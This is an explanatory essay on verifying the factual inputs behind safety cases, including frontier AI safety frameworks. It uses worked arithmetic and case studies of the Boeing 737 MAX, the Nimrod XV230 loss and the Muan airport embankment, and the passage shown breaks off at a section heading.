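# Checking the facts behind safety assessments and AI safety cases

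## Safety cases and the facts they rest on

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The system may be a pacemaker, a railway signalling network or an oil platform. The organisation responsible for it usually writes the safety case, often because a regulator will not approve the system without one. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note in *Safety Cases* that new defence, nuclear and rail systems in Britain need a safety case before approval. They trace the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. The term became widely known through the offshore oil industry. After the Piper Alpha platform burned in the North Sea in 1988, a public inquiry under Lord Cullen led to rules requiring operators to argue in writing that their installations are safe.

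AI companies have begun to produce related documents. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), at least 12 companies had frontier safety frameworks by November 2025. These frameworks set out the tests and precautions the companies intend to use as their models become more capable. Some developers also publish risk reports, which are written arguments about how much risk their models pose and serve much the same purpose as safety cases.

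A reviewer can test the reasoning in a safety case using only the document. But the reasoning rests on facts the reviewer did not observe, such as a measured distance, a count of hazards, or the result of a test on a particular version of the system. Checking these facts takes access, time and sometimes a surveyor.

### Claims, argument and evidence

The usual layout of a safety case dates from the 1990s, when researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard borrowed from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on everyday argument. The top level is a claim, for instance that a pacemaker will fail no more than once in 100,000 years of use. The next level divides that claim into smaller ones, such as claims about the battery, wiring and software, and explains why together they establish the main claim. The bottom level is the evidence, which includes test results, inspection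 records and calculations.

Many authors draw this as a diagram. In the most common notation, Goal Structuring Notation, claims go in rectangles, evidence in circles and assumptions in ovals, as Pasman and Rogers describe in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*. The ovals are useful because they show which premises have no support of their own. The circles are less informative, because a distance surveyed last month looks the same as one copied from an old file.

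An explosives store makes a convenient small example, because nearly the whole argument fits into one formula. A common rule for the least distance between a store and an inhabited building is

D = K × W^(1/3)

where D is the distance in feet, W the weight of explosive in pounds, and K a constant that depends on what the rule is meant to protect and how much damage the authority will tolerate. The cube root comes from the physics of blast: eight times as much explosive produces the same peak pressure at only twice the distance. With K = 40 and 100,000 lb in the store, the cube root of W is about 46.4 and the required distance about 1,857 ft.

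Suppose the owner's site plan shows the nearest house at exactly 1,857 ft. The safety case then has a claim (the house is far enough away), an argument (the rule) and two pieces of evidence (the stock record and the plan). Now suppose the plan is wrong and the house is 10% closer, at about 1,671 ft. Rearranging the formula gives the weight allowed at that distance, W = (D/K)^3. Since 0.9 cubed is 0.729, the permitted quantity drops to about 72,900 lb, 27% less than the store holds.

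The owner's argument is logically valid, meaning that if its premises were true, its conclusion would have to be true. But one premise is false, so the owner's document no longer gives any reason to think the house is safe. The house may still be safe, because K may include a generous margin or a hill may stand in the way.

Some false premises do no harm. If the plan had placed the house at 5,000 ft when it stood at 4,500 ft, the store would still comply easily. A factual input is load-bearing if the conclusion would change were it false, and simple arithmetic can often identify these inputs. The house's actual protection is measured by the distance D divided by the cube root of the explosive weight W. If the distance is 10% shorter than recorded, that figure falls from 40 to 36. If the store holds 10% more explosive than recorded, it falls only to about 38.7. An assessor with limited time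 should therefore measure the distance before weighing the stock, unless there is reason to think the stock records are much less accurate than the recorded distance.

### Four kinds of support for a fact

The owner could support the figure of 1,857 ft in several ways, which differ a good deal in the errors they would catch.

The strongest check is independent re-measurement. The assessor sends a surveyor who has no connection with the owner to measure the distance again with different instruments. The second measurement should not share the first one's sources of error. A surveyor who starts from the same misplaced boundary marker will get the same wrong answer and make everyone more confident in it.

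A check against original records costs less. The assessor compares the number in the safety case with the first surveyor's field notes. This finds copying errors, bad unit conversions and figures that belong to another building. It cannot find mistakes the surveyor made in the field, because the notes contain them too.

With an attestation, the owner signs a statement that the distance is 1,857 ft and gives the reader no means of checking. The statement has some value because a named person has accepted responsibility, may face punishment for lying, and may know things that aren't recorded in any file. But honest people sometimes sign wrong statements, so the reader can be no more confident in the number than in the owner's honesty and knowledge.

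The last category is bare assumption, where the document gives a number that nobody vouches for. Sometimes the document labels the number as an assumption, but often it does not, and readers learn that nothing was measured only if they ask.

This ranking is a rule of thumb, since careful original notes are better evidence than a careless re-measurement. For some facts, the higher-ranked options hardly exist. If a company says it never did a certain thing when training a model, a reviewer has no obvious way to measure that directly, and attestation may be the only evidence available unless somebody kept good records.

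### What independent assessors examine

British engineering has a recognised role for an outside reader of safety cases, the independent safety assessor (ISA). Four professional bodies, including the Institution of Engineering and Technology, support a working group that publishes advice for ISAs. Under the group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), the assessor must decide independently whether the safety case shows that the system is safe, and must support that decision with their own argument and evidence. The client may comment on the assessor's report before it is final but may not veto it or demand changes.

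Two choices determine how hard the assessor looks. Coverage is how many strands of the argument the assessor follows, all of them or only the riskiest. Depth is how far down each strand the assessor goes, from the top-level claims towards the raw evidence. The ISA Working Group also pairs weaker and stronger methods for each kind of material, several of which bear directly on factual inputs:

| What the assessor examines | Less rigorous | More rigorous |
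|---|---|---|
| Validity of evidence | Is it plausible? | Compare it with independent data for the specific environment |
| Calculations | Is the result plausible? | Repeat them, try a different method, test their sensitivity |
| Tests | Are the results plausible? | Examine the method, conduct, coverage and relevance as well |
| Completeness of the hazard list | Informal look | Structured analysis |
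| Precautions against hazards | Confirm that they exist and seem plausible, for selected hazards | Analyse the argument and evidence for every hazard |

The left-hand column would not have caught the problem with the explosives store, because a house could plausibly be at either 1,857 ft or 1,671 ft. Only a comparison with independent data can show which figure is right, and the assessor decides whether to make it.

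The working group has a sensible principle for that decision. Effort should rise with the likelihood of serious errors in the safety case and with the worst harm the system could do, not with the risk that the safety case reports. A major mistake may well make the reported risk tiny, and an assessor who relaxes on reading that will miss the mistake. Novel technology, complexity and a history of weak safety cases from the same authors all call for more suspicion. Assessors should also be more suspicious when the authors are inexperienced or have long experience, because long experience breeds complacency.

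It is hard to say how well any of this works in practice. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, found very little research on whether the method improves safety. The main study relies on a literature review and on interviews in which practitioners described their own work. Habli and colleagues also see a need to answer the long-standing criticism that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that agrees with them. Some newer methods try to counter this tendency. In Assurance 2.0, for example, authors look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would invalidate a step of the argument if true.

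Others have tried to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves. Pasman and Rogers describe a review in which Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway looked for cases where twelve published techniques would give implausible answers, and found one for each technique. If an assessor enters unchecked facts into such a technique, the resulting number is no better supported than those facts.

### How an input goes wrong

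The most familiar fault is a measurement error. The surveyor of the explosives store might have measured from the wrong wall, or someone might have misunderstood the figure when it was passed on. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another was written for metric ones. The natural remedy is to measure again, though checking the original records is often enough to clear up a misunderstanding.

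An accurate input may also mislead if it was chosen from several. If the owner holds three surveys, at 1,700, 1,790 and 1,857 ft, and cites only the third, an assessor who checks the cited figure against that survey's field notes will find that they match. This check won't reveal the two surveys that the safety case omits, so the assessor also has to ask what else the owner had. The omission need not be dishonest. Pasman and Rogers observe that competent analysts working on the same plant can reach results that differ by orders of magnitude, depending on the data and assumptions that each considers reasonable. With that much latitude, a preference for the convenient figure can greatly affect the result without anyone noticing, including the person who has the preference.

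An input can also be incomplete. Every distance on the owner's plan may be right while the plan omits a house. Statements such as "we have identified all the hazards" are coverage claims, which say how much of something the authors examined, and checking the listed items cannot test them. The assessor has to search for something missing from the list, as the review of the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 did when it found hazards that the safety case had left unassessed. Pasman and Rogers count identifying hazards among the most serious problems in risk assessment, and doubt that anyone can be sure a list of accident scenarios is complete.

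Finally, an input may be out of date. The surveyor measured correctly and the owner copied the figure correctly, but somebody has since built a house on the near side of the road. A check against the original records will seem to confirm the number, even though the records describe a situation that no longer exists. To find this fault, a reviewer has to ask when each fact was established and what has changed since. In a large engineering project, the people who know what has changed may never meet the people who review the safety assessment.

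### An out-of-date number: the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a software function called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Each time, a faulty sensor had given MCAS a false reading of the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

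Boeing first designed MCAS to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft received its certificate, test pilots found that it handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing's engineers extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and the programme's leaders heard the proposal at a meeting on 30 March, according to the US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The stabiliser could travel 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so the higher limit cut the number of uncorrected activations needed to use that full range from seven to two.

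Boeing's staff reviewed their hazard assessment after the change, but their safety assessment of the stabiliser system still used the old limit of 0.6 degrees. Their simulator trials of an unwanted activation did not go beyond 0.6 degrees either.

The official inquiries agree on much of the reason the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, did not notice. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had submitted no documents to the FAA detailing the increase in power, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers did not.

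Boeing, however, told the House Transportation Committee that it had informed the FAA of the expanded design many times, and that FAA personnel had watched the new version operate during certification flights. Both accounts can be true, because some people at the FAA could have known about the expanded design while those reviewing the safety assessment did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), an international panel convened by the FAA, reached much the same view, finding that information about MCAS had gone in fragments to groups that had little contact with one another. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) also found that Boeing had not updated several certification documents as the design evolved.

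The review arrangements made the gap easier to miss. US law lets the FAA delegate approvals to employees of the manufacturer. In April 2015 the agency decided to keep approval of the stabiliser safety analysis for itself. The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing submitted a revision in November 2016, eight months after the redesign, and that in December the FAA accepted it and handed approval over to Boeing's own unit. At the time of JATR's review, the FAA office that supervised Boeing had 24 engineers, while about 1,500 Boeing employees had delegated authority. JATR's complaint was that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals independently, not that it delegated approvals. The panel also criticised the rule for new versions of old aircraft, which lets a manufacturer reassess only the parts that a change affects. It said the rule dealt poorly with changes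 that accumulate and interact.

After the first crash, the FAA examined its own handling of MCAS. According to the House Transportation Committee, the agency wrote a draft, never finished, that acknowledged gaps in the information from Boeing but identified no breach of the rules. If there was no breach, a manufacturer could comply with the process while a reviewer relied on a number that had been wrong for months.

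The crashes cannot be blamed on the figure of 0.6 alone. JATR thought that FAA specialists with a full picture of MCAS would probably have demanded a special technical paper, and that the work on it would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main pitch control. That is a judgement about what people would have done, though a well-informed one. Other inputs to the assessment were also bad. MCAS took its reading from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. When a Boeing engineer asked by email in June 2016 what would happen if the reading was faulty, a colleague wrongly attested, in a passing reply, that MCAS would shut down immediately.

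Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and respond within about four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. JATR looked for studies supporting the guidance on pilots' reaction times and found none, so the hazard rating depended on a number that was little more than an assumption. The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had evidence against it from one of its own tests, in which a pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic. Correcting 0.6 to 2.5 would not have fixed these assumptions about pilots.

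### What a doubtful fact does to a small risk

Safety assessments often conclude that the chance of disaster is very small, such as one in a million. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a simple way to think about how far to trust such a number, given that some input may be wrong. The paper discusses arguments that a particle accelerator could not destroy the Earth, but its reasoning is general.

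Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. An analyst who reports a probability for X is really reporting P(X | A), the probability of disaster provided that the argument is sound. The reader wants P(X), the probability of disaster full stop, and the two are related by

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. In the example that Ord and colleagues give, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it has. The overall risk then comes to just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

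The same calculation applies to a single factual input. Suppose the calculated risk is 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that a key input is false, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The case where the input is true contributes 0.000001 × 0.99, or 0.99 in a million, and the case where it is false contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or 10 in a million. The total risk is about 11 in a million, and roughly nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the input is false.

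Once the calculated risk is very small, checking facts can reduce the total risk more than further engineering, at least on paper, and it is often cheaper. Suppose engineers make the calculated risk ten times lower but leave the doubtful input unchecked. The total falls only from about 11 in a million to 10.1. If someone instead checks the input and reduces the chance that it is false from 1% to 0.1%, the total falls to about 2 in a million.

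Doubts about separate inputs also add up. If a safety case depends on 20 independent inputs, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.99^20, or about 82%. If even one false input would raise the risk to 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is about 183 in a million.

When a reported probability is already close to zero, a flawed analysis is more likely to have understated the risk than overstated it, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary risks the error might just as well go in either direction. The correction for possible flaws therefore hardly matters for large risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

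The numbers that go into the method are less certain than the method itself. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true chance that a given input is false, but argue that rough estimates are enough to change how one reads a very small risk. They knew of no reliable statistics on calculation errors in risk assessment, so they used evidence from other fields to show that errors are common. One statistical model suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the leading ones do. Studies of hospital drug charts implied dose errors in about 1 to 2% of cases, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had flaws in about 11% of its statistical results. None of these is a rate for safety cases, so the 1% in the example above is an illustration, and a reader who thinks it too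 high or too low can substitute another number to see how the result changes.

Ord and colleagues argue that checking is worthwhile even though every argument and every check might be flawed. A second argument reduces the doubt as long as it is independent of the first, because both would then have to fail. For the same reason, it helps to check a factual input by sending a different surveyor with different instruments. If two measurements each have a 1% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. The second measurement adds very little if both surveyors worked from the same misplaced marker. Ord and colleagues' error estimates also exclude deliberate fraud, which they set aside in a footnote, so a reader who has only the developer's word for a fact would have to add an allowance for it.

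## Nimrod XV230: a safety case with unassessed hazards

The safety case for the Nimrod, a British maritime patrol aircraft, listed the hazard that later destroyed one of the aircraft, but its writers never properly assessed that hazard. When they handed the work over as complete, about 40% of the hazards on their list were still marked "Open".

The Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown the Nimrod, a descendant of the Comet airliner, since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 took on 22,000 lb of fuel from a tanker in mid-air during a routine flight over southern Afghanistan. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230*, the crew received fire and smoke warnings about 90 seconds later. They sent a distress call and turned towards Kandahar. Six minutes after the first warning, the pilot of a nearby Harrier reported that the Nimrod had exploded. All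 14 people aboard died.

### The cause of the fire

Fighting kept the RAF's Board of Inquiry away from the crash site, and most of the wreckage soon disappeared, probably taken by local people. The Board worked from the flight data recorder, a damaged mission tape, witnesses, and evidence troops collected on the ground. It placed the fire in the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment near where the right wing joins the fuselage. Fuel pipes there ran close to a duct that carried air from the engines at 400°C or more. The Board thought fuel had either overflowed from the main tank during refuelling or leaked from a coupling, then reached the hot metal through a gap between two types of insulation.

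The government then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister known for aviation cases, to examine how the Ministry of Defence (MOD) had judged the aircraft fit to fly. He published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) nearly two years later. Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, gives his main findings. He had no doubt that the duct had ignited the fuel. Using evidence the Board did not have, he also concluded that the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, and that a leaking coupling was a less likely source.

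The danger had built up over 20 years. In about 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct, which let the crew use hot air from one engine to restart another in flight. In about 1979 British Aerospace, the forerunner of BAE Systems, added a cooling pack that used the same hot air, and in about 1989 it added a permanent system for refuelling in the air. Haddon-Cave found design flaws at all three stages. The international panel that reviewed the 737 MAX had a similar worry about changes that accumulate and interact.

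The people responsible for the aircraft already knew about the danger. FlightGlobal reported that flight tests of a cancelled radar version of the Nimrod had revealed it in the mid-1980s, and that the RAF confirmed nobody had fixed the problem on the patrol aircraft. An assessor 15 years later could have found this hazard in the manufacturer's history.

### How BAE Systems compiled the hazard list

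Regulations made safety cases compulsory for British military aircraft in September 2002, after BAE Systems had begun one for the Nimrod. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* reports that the work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. BAE carried out the first two phases, in which it was to identify and assess the hazards. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the MOD group that managed the fleet, carried out the third and dealt with whatever BAE had left unresolved. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, served as independent adviser.

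Haddon-Cave described the result as an exercise in archaeology. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that he meant a search for old design data and other historical documents in place of fresh analysis. An assessor can learn from such documents where a duct should run and what insulation the designers chose, but not whether the insulation still covers the duct after 30 years of flying and repairs. The Board of Inquiry noted visible gaps in the insulation on other Nimrods.

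The people most likely to know about such gaps worked at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base in Scotland. Haddon-Cave (2017), *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, says that none of its aircrew or engineers helped draw up the safety case and very few knew it existed. The speech also complains that safety cases for old military aircraft generally assessed the aircraft "as designed" and ignored their age. Some of the consultants involved might never have examined the type of aircraft they were writing about.

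BAE's staff identified the danger of fire from the hot duct and listed it as Hazard H73, but they did not finish dealing with it. According to the executive summary, BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Many of the entries had only a vague recommendation for further work. H73 was both open and unclassified, so the two shares overlap and can't be added. At least 40% of the hazards therefore lacked a finished assessment, and the true figure may have approached 70%.

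A reader can count the unfinished entries in a hazard list to check whether every listed hazard has been assessed, but can't tell from the list whether any hazards are missing. The Nimrod safety case failed this check, which requires reading the reports but needs no surveyor or aircraft and little engineering knowledge.

Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, warned of a related trap in safety case diagrams, and Haddon-Cave repeated the warning in his speech. An author writes that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and refers the reader to the hazard log. The word "identified" limits the claim to hazards already in the log, and a reader who never looks at the log cannot know whether even those have been acceptably mitigated.

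### The likelihood given to Hazard H73

The project team eventually rated H73 "Tolerable". Risk ratings of this kind depend on how bad an accident would be and how likely it is. A fire beside a fuel tank in flight could easily destroy the aircraft, so the rating depended almost entirely on how likely such a fire was.

Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the project team, gave evidence about this at the inquest in May 2008. His account appears in a BBC report copied into a pilots' forum thread, *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. Participants at a meeting in August 2004 graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable". Baber admitted that the grade should have been higher, and said that with later knowledge the Nimrod would not have been passed as safe to fly. The Board of Inquiry had already criticised the "overly optimistic" categorisation of the danger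 from fuel and hot air in the bay.

The Society of Petroleum Engineers reports that the rate of fuel leaks on the Nimrod rose from 0.5 to 3.5 per thousand flying hours between 1980 and 2000. Nobody analysed the trend. In the Review chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, Haddon-Cave lists the lack of leak monitoring and of any historical analysis of duct failures among the failures of the fleet's managers. Calling a fire in the dry bay "improbable" was a judgement about how likely fuel was to escape and hot metal to be exposed, and the managers had not analysed the history of either.

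For a leak to cause a fire in one bay, it has to occur there and the fuel has to touch exposed metal, so the chance of a fire can't be read directly from the leak rate for the whole fuel system. Suppose, for illustration, that one leak in 50 occurs in the dry bay and that the fuel meets the hot duct in one of every 100 such cases. At 3.5 leaks per thousand hours, there would be one fire in about 1.4 million flying hours. If the fuel meets the duct in one case out of five, there would be one fire in about 71,000 hours. An assessor needed the maintenance records to find out how many leaks happened in the bay, and had to inspect the insulation in some aircraft.

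Even a careful count of leaking pipes and couplings might have missed the most likely cause of the accident. According to Haddon-Cave, the fuel probably overflowed during refuelling, so it could have escaped even if every coupling was sound. Assessing H73 properly required identifying all the ways fuel could enter the bay, as well as estimating how often the known ones occurred.

The fleet's leaks were hard to count after the accident too. In May 2008, the figure being quoted was 111 leaks since the crash. *Nimrod fuel leaks exceed 300 mark* (Irwin Mitchell, 2008) later reported that this covered only tanks inside the fuselage and that the total was above 300. Anyone who relied on the lower figure was therefore leaving out leaks in the rest of the fuel system. Irwin Mitchell represented the victims' families. The RAF had also stepped up its inspections after the crash, which would have turned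 up more leaks, so the higher figure doesn't show that the aircraft had suddenly become worse.

In November 2004, three months after the meeting that Baber described, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The rupture was another chance to reconsider H73, because the safety case was not finished until the following March.

### What each reviewer had read

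BAE's managers knew what their company's reports contained, but at handover meetings in 2004 they gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that the task was properly complete and ready for approval. In the executive summary, Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open and unclassified. He later said that the handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

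QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the BAE reports. It had sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, and asked no intelligent questions there. Haddon-Cave also found that QinetiQ never clarified its role as independent adviser. It did not form its own judgement, which an independent safety assessor should do.

The MOD project team failed to read the reports carefully or otherwise check BAE's work. Its leaders had given a relatively junior person the job of managing the safety case, without enough supervision. They had also failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit it. After accepting BAE's work, the team took on the remaining hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable".

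Three organisations backed the safety case, but only BAE knew the reports thoroughly. QinetiQ approved documents that its staff had not opened, and the project team's approval was little better. Both approvals relied on BAE's description of its work, so neither could reduce the chance of an error in it, although an outsider might have taken them for separate checks.

Haddon-Cave thought that general confidence in the aircraft had made this behaviour easier. Those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they came to treat the safety case as paperwork. A long record is evidence of safety, but it can support only a modest claim about rare disasters. As a rule of thumb, if something has never happened in n hours, its rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. A fleet that had flown 300,000 hours without a fire of this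 kind could still have a rate as high as one fire per 100,000 hours. Hours flown before the refuelling system was fitted provide no evidence about overflows from it, so the useful record was shorter than 30 years.

The project team was also short of time and attention. The MOD had set its logistics organisation a target of cutting output costs by 20% between 2000 and 2005/06, while wars in Afghanistan and Iraq increased the demands on the aircraft. An internal review team had warned in 1998 about the strain on the Nimrod force, but its concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that year as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Baber told Haddon-Cave that he felt "abandoned" when the MOD removed a layer of senior supervision above him. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, Haddon-Cave treats these pressures as part of the explanation but not as an excuse for the individuals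 he criticised.

### The responses to the findings

BAE responded to the Review by saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). This is true in a narrow sense, since the Ministry of Defence had acknowledged in its *Publication of the Board of Inquiry (BOI) Report* (2007) that the Board could not identify the cause with absolute certainty. But Haddon-Cave's criticism of BAE did not depend on where the fuel came from, because the hazards would still have been open, and the customer still misled about them, if XV230 had landed safely.

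QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the report and would seek to learn from it. Bob Ainsworth, the Defence Secretary, apologised again on behalf of the Ministry of Defence and the RAF, and accepted that Haddon-Cave had identified key areas where the department had failed in its duty.

Haddon-Cave's largest claim was that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. There is good evidence that a remedy was available. Soon after the crash, the RAF stopped using the hot-air pipe to the cooling pack and limited the fuel in the No. 1 tank, and neither change required a new aircraft. It is less certain that anyone would have acted on a correct assessment, because people in the same system had already failed to follow up the findings of the 1980s flight tests and dismissed the 1998 warning. Still, a well-documented hazard with a high rating would have been harder to ignore,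 and someone would at least have had to sign off on the decision to keep flying.

The MOD's account of its own progress also needed checking. On the day it published the Board's report, it announced that it had already implemented the "vast majority" of the 33 recommendations. But FlightGlobal reported that the MOD had accepted only 21 of them (64%), was still considering eight and had rejected four.

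### "Paper safety" and the new rules

Haddon-Cave used the phrase "paper safety" for documents that reassure their readers without making anything safer. In his 2017 speech he listed a dozen common failings of military safety cases. Writers gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, produced long, obscure documents, and argued that an aircraft was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe. Auditors checked how a safety case had been produced and paid too little attention to its contents.

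He noted that Lord Cullen had heard much the same about the railways in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove crash. A former railway inspector testified there that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. Such an auditor could have confirmed that the Nimrod safety case had a plan, meetings and signatures, and still have missed H73.

Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when properly used. He recommended that the MOD rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would start from the risks instead of assuming safety. He wanted the regulator and the armed services to write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have one concise document, backed by one risk register and kept up to date throughout its life. His acronym for the style he wanted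 was SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

Most of this addresses the failures on the Nimrod fairly directly. Busy officials are more likely to read a short document, and mechanics who work on a duct know the state of its insulation. Writing the document in-house removes the contractor's temptation to call a job finished so they can hand it over. A separate check is still needed, because an armed service can also want its aircraft to look safe. Haddon-Cave made independence one of the four principles for the wider system, alongside leadership, people and simplicity.

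The government accepted nearly all of his recommendations. He counted 84 of them in a 2013 speech, *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales. The main result was a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. It was formed in April 2010, and its new set of regulations dates from August 2011, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

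The proposed name did not last. *MASSC Issue 3*, the Military Aviation Authority's manual on the subject, still calls the documents safety cases. It has a chapter on common pitfalls, with the Nimrod safety case as the main example. It also treats confidence in the safety case as a separate topic from whether the hazards are under control.

There is less evidence about whether the new arrangements work. Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, points to the RAF's Sentry radar aircraft, which it grounded in 2016 after a routine inspection found faults in the wiring and cabin conditioning. Later press reports described arcing wires under the floor and fire blankets that were not fireproof. At a seminar on ageing aircraft the following year, participants were still discussing poor wiring maintenance on the fleet. Aerossurance thought this raised doubts about how much had changed since 2006,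 though it also praised the action taken by the new officials in charge. One fleet is limited evidence about a regulator, and in this case an inspection found the faults before anyone was hurt.

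## Muan Airport: the distance from the runway to a concrete embankment

South Korea's transport ministry had a fairly accurate figure for the distance between the runway at Muan International Airport and an embankment with concrete inside it, but its officials were mistaken about which rule that distance had to satisfy. For years they also approved the embankment as a structure that would break if an aircraft hit it, which was false.

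On 29 December 2024, Jeju Air flight 2216, a Boeing 737-800 from Bangkok, was approaching Muan when the control tower warned the pilots about birds. According to the Aviation and Railway Accident Investigation Board's *Aviation Accident Preliminary Report* (2025), both flight recorders stopped a minute later, and the pilots then declared an emergency because of a bird strike. They turned and landed in the opposite direction without the landing gear down. The aircraft slid off the southern end of the runway and struck the embankment about four minutes after the recorders stopped. All 175 passengers and four of the six crew died.

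The embankment supported a localizer, a row of antennas whose signal helps pilots line up with the runway. A localizer has to stand beyond the end of the runway and in line with it, which is also where an aircraft goes if it fails to stop. Aviation authorities therefore want that area to be clear and anything that has to stand there to break easily.

### Where a safety area begins and ends

The strip is the ground immediately around a runway. At Muan it extends 60 m past the runway's end. The runway end safety area starts where the strip ends and is meant to limit the damage to an aircraft that overruns. The international minimum length for this area is 90 m, and the recommended length is 240 m. Korea's standard for building airports gives the same figures.

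Korea's standard for operating airports separately requires navigation equipment within 240 m of the end of the strip to break easily in a collision and stand as low as possible (김, 2026, *경찰, '무안공항 여객기 참사' 국토부 공무원 7명 송치…허위자료 작성 혐의*). The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, has criteria for objects within 300 m of the runway's end. When the strip extends 60 m past the runway's end, both limits fall in the same place.

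A 2016 accident at Incheon, Seoul's main airport, provides some evidence that breakable supports work. The localizers there stand on light bases close to the ground. A UPS cargo aircraft ran off the runway, hit a localizer and suffered little damage, according to *Muan Airport fails to meet safety regulations on localizer setup* (Yun, 2024).

The table gives the main distances at Muan from both starting points.

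| Point | Metres from the runway's end | Metres from the strip's end |
|---|---|---|
| End of the strip | 60 | 0 |
| End of the shortest permitted safety area | 150 | 90 |
| End of Muan's safety area, as documented | 259 | 199 |
| Embankment | 264 | 204 |
| End of the recommended safety area, and of the zone for breakable equipment | 300 | 240 |
| Airport's outer wall | 323 | 263 |

The 264 m comes from The Korea Times' *Ministry defends Muan Airport concrete mound, bird strike confirmed* (2025), and the 199 m from the manual of Korea Airports Corporation (KAC), the state company that runs the airport. The manual gives 202 m for the other direction. These figures are slightly inconsistent, and The Korea Times' *Jeju Air crash highlights need for revised regulations* (2025) gives a distance of about 250 m from the runway. The differences don't affect the result, because a distance of 250 to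 264 m places the embankment 190 to 204 m beyond the strip, inside the 240 m zone. Its recorded position was roughly correct, unlike that of the house in the explosives example.

A mistake about where to measure from would have mattered more. Someone who forgot the strip and compared 264 m with 240 m would conclude that the embankment was 24 m outside the zone, when it was 36 m inside. Journalists made this kind of mistake in both directions. Yun treated the 199 m and 202 m as distances from the runway. *South Korea admits concrete mound in Jeju Air crash was unsafe* (Nelson, 2026) described the rule as covering structures within 240 m of the end of the runway, which would have exempted the embankment.

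The ministry's argument depended on where the safety area ended. At a briefing on 7 January 2025, Joo Jong-wan, its head of aviation policy, said that the area had to reach "up to" the localizer. On this reading, the area at Muan was 199 m long, more than the mandatory 90 m, and stopped at the embankment, leaving the embankment outside it. Joo said that no Korean or international rule governed the materials of structures outside the safety area. Critics read the same standard as requiring the area to include the localizer, which would make the embankment an obstacle inside the area.

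The wording could have either meaning, but under the ministry's reading, the obstacle itself oddly marks the end of the area that must be free of obstacles. A solid concrete localizer base 91 m beyond the strip would therefore comply.

The operating standard made this dispute unnecessary, because its 240 m limit applies wherever the safety area ends. Joo mentioned the standard at the same briefing, but said it had not applied to the construction because it took effect in 2010, three years after the airport opened. This was a reasonable point about the original builders, but KAC had since rebuilt part of the embankment.

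### From the 1999 design to the 2024 slab

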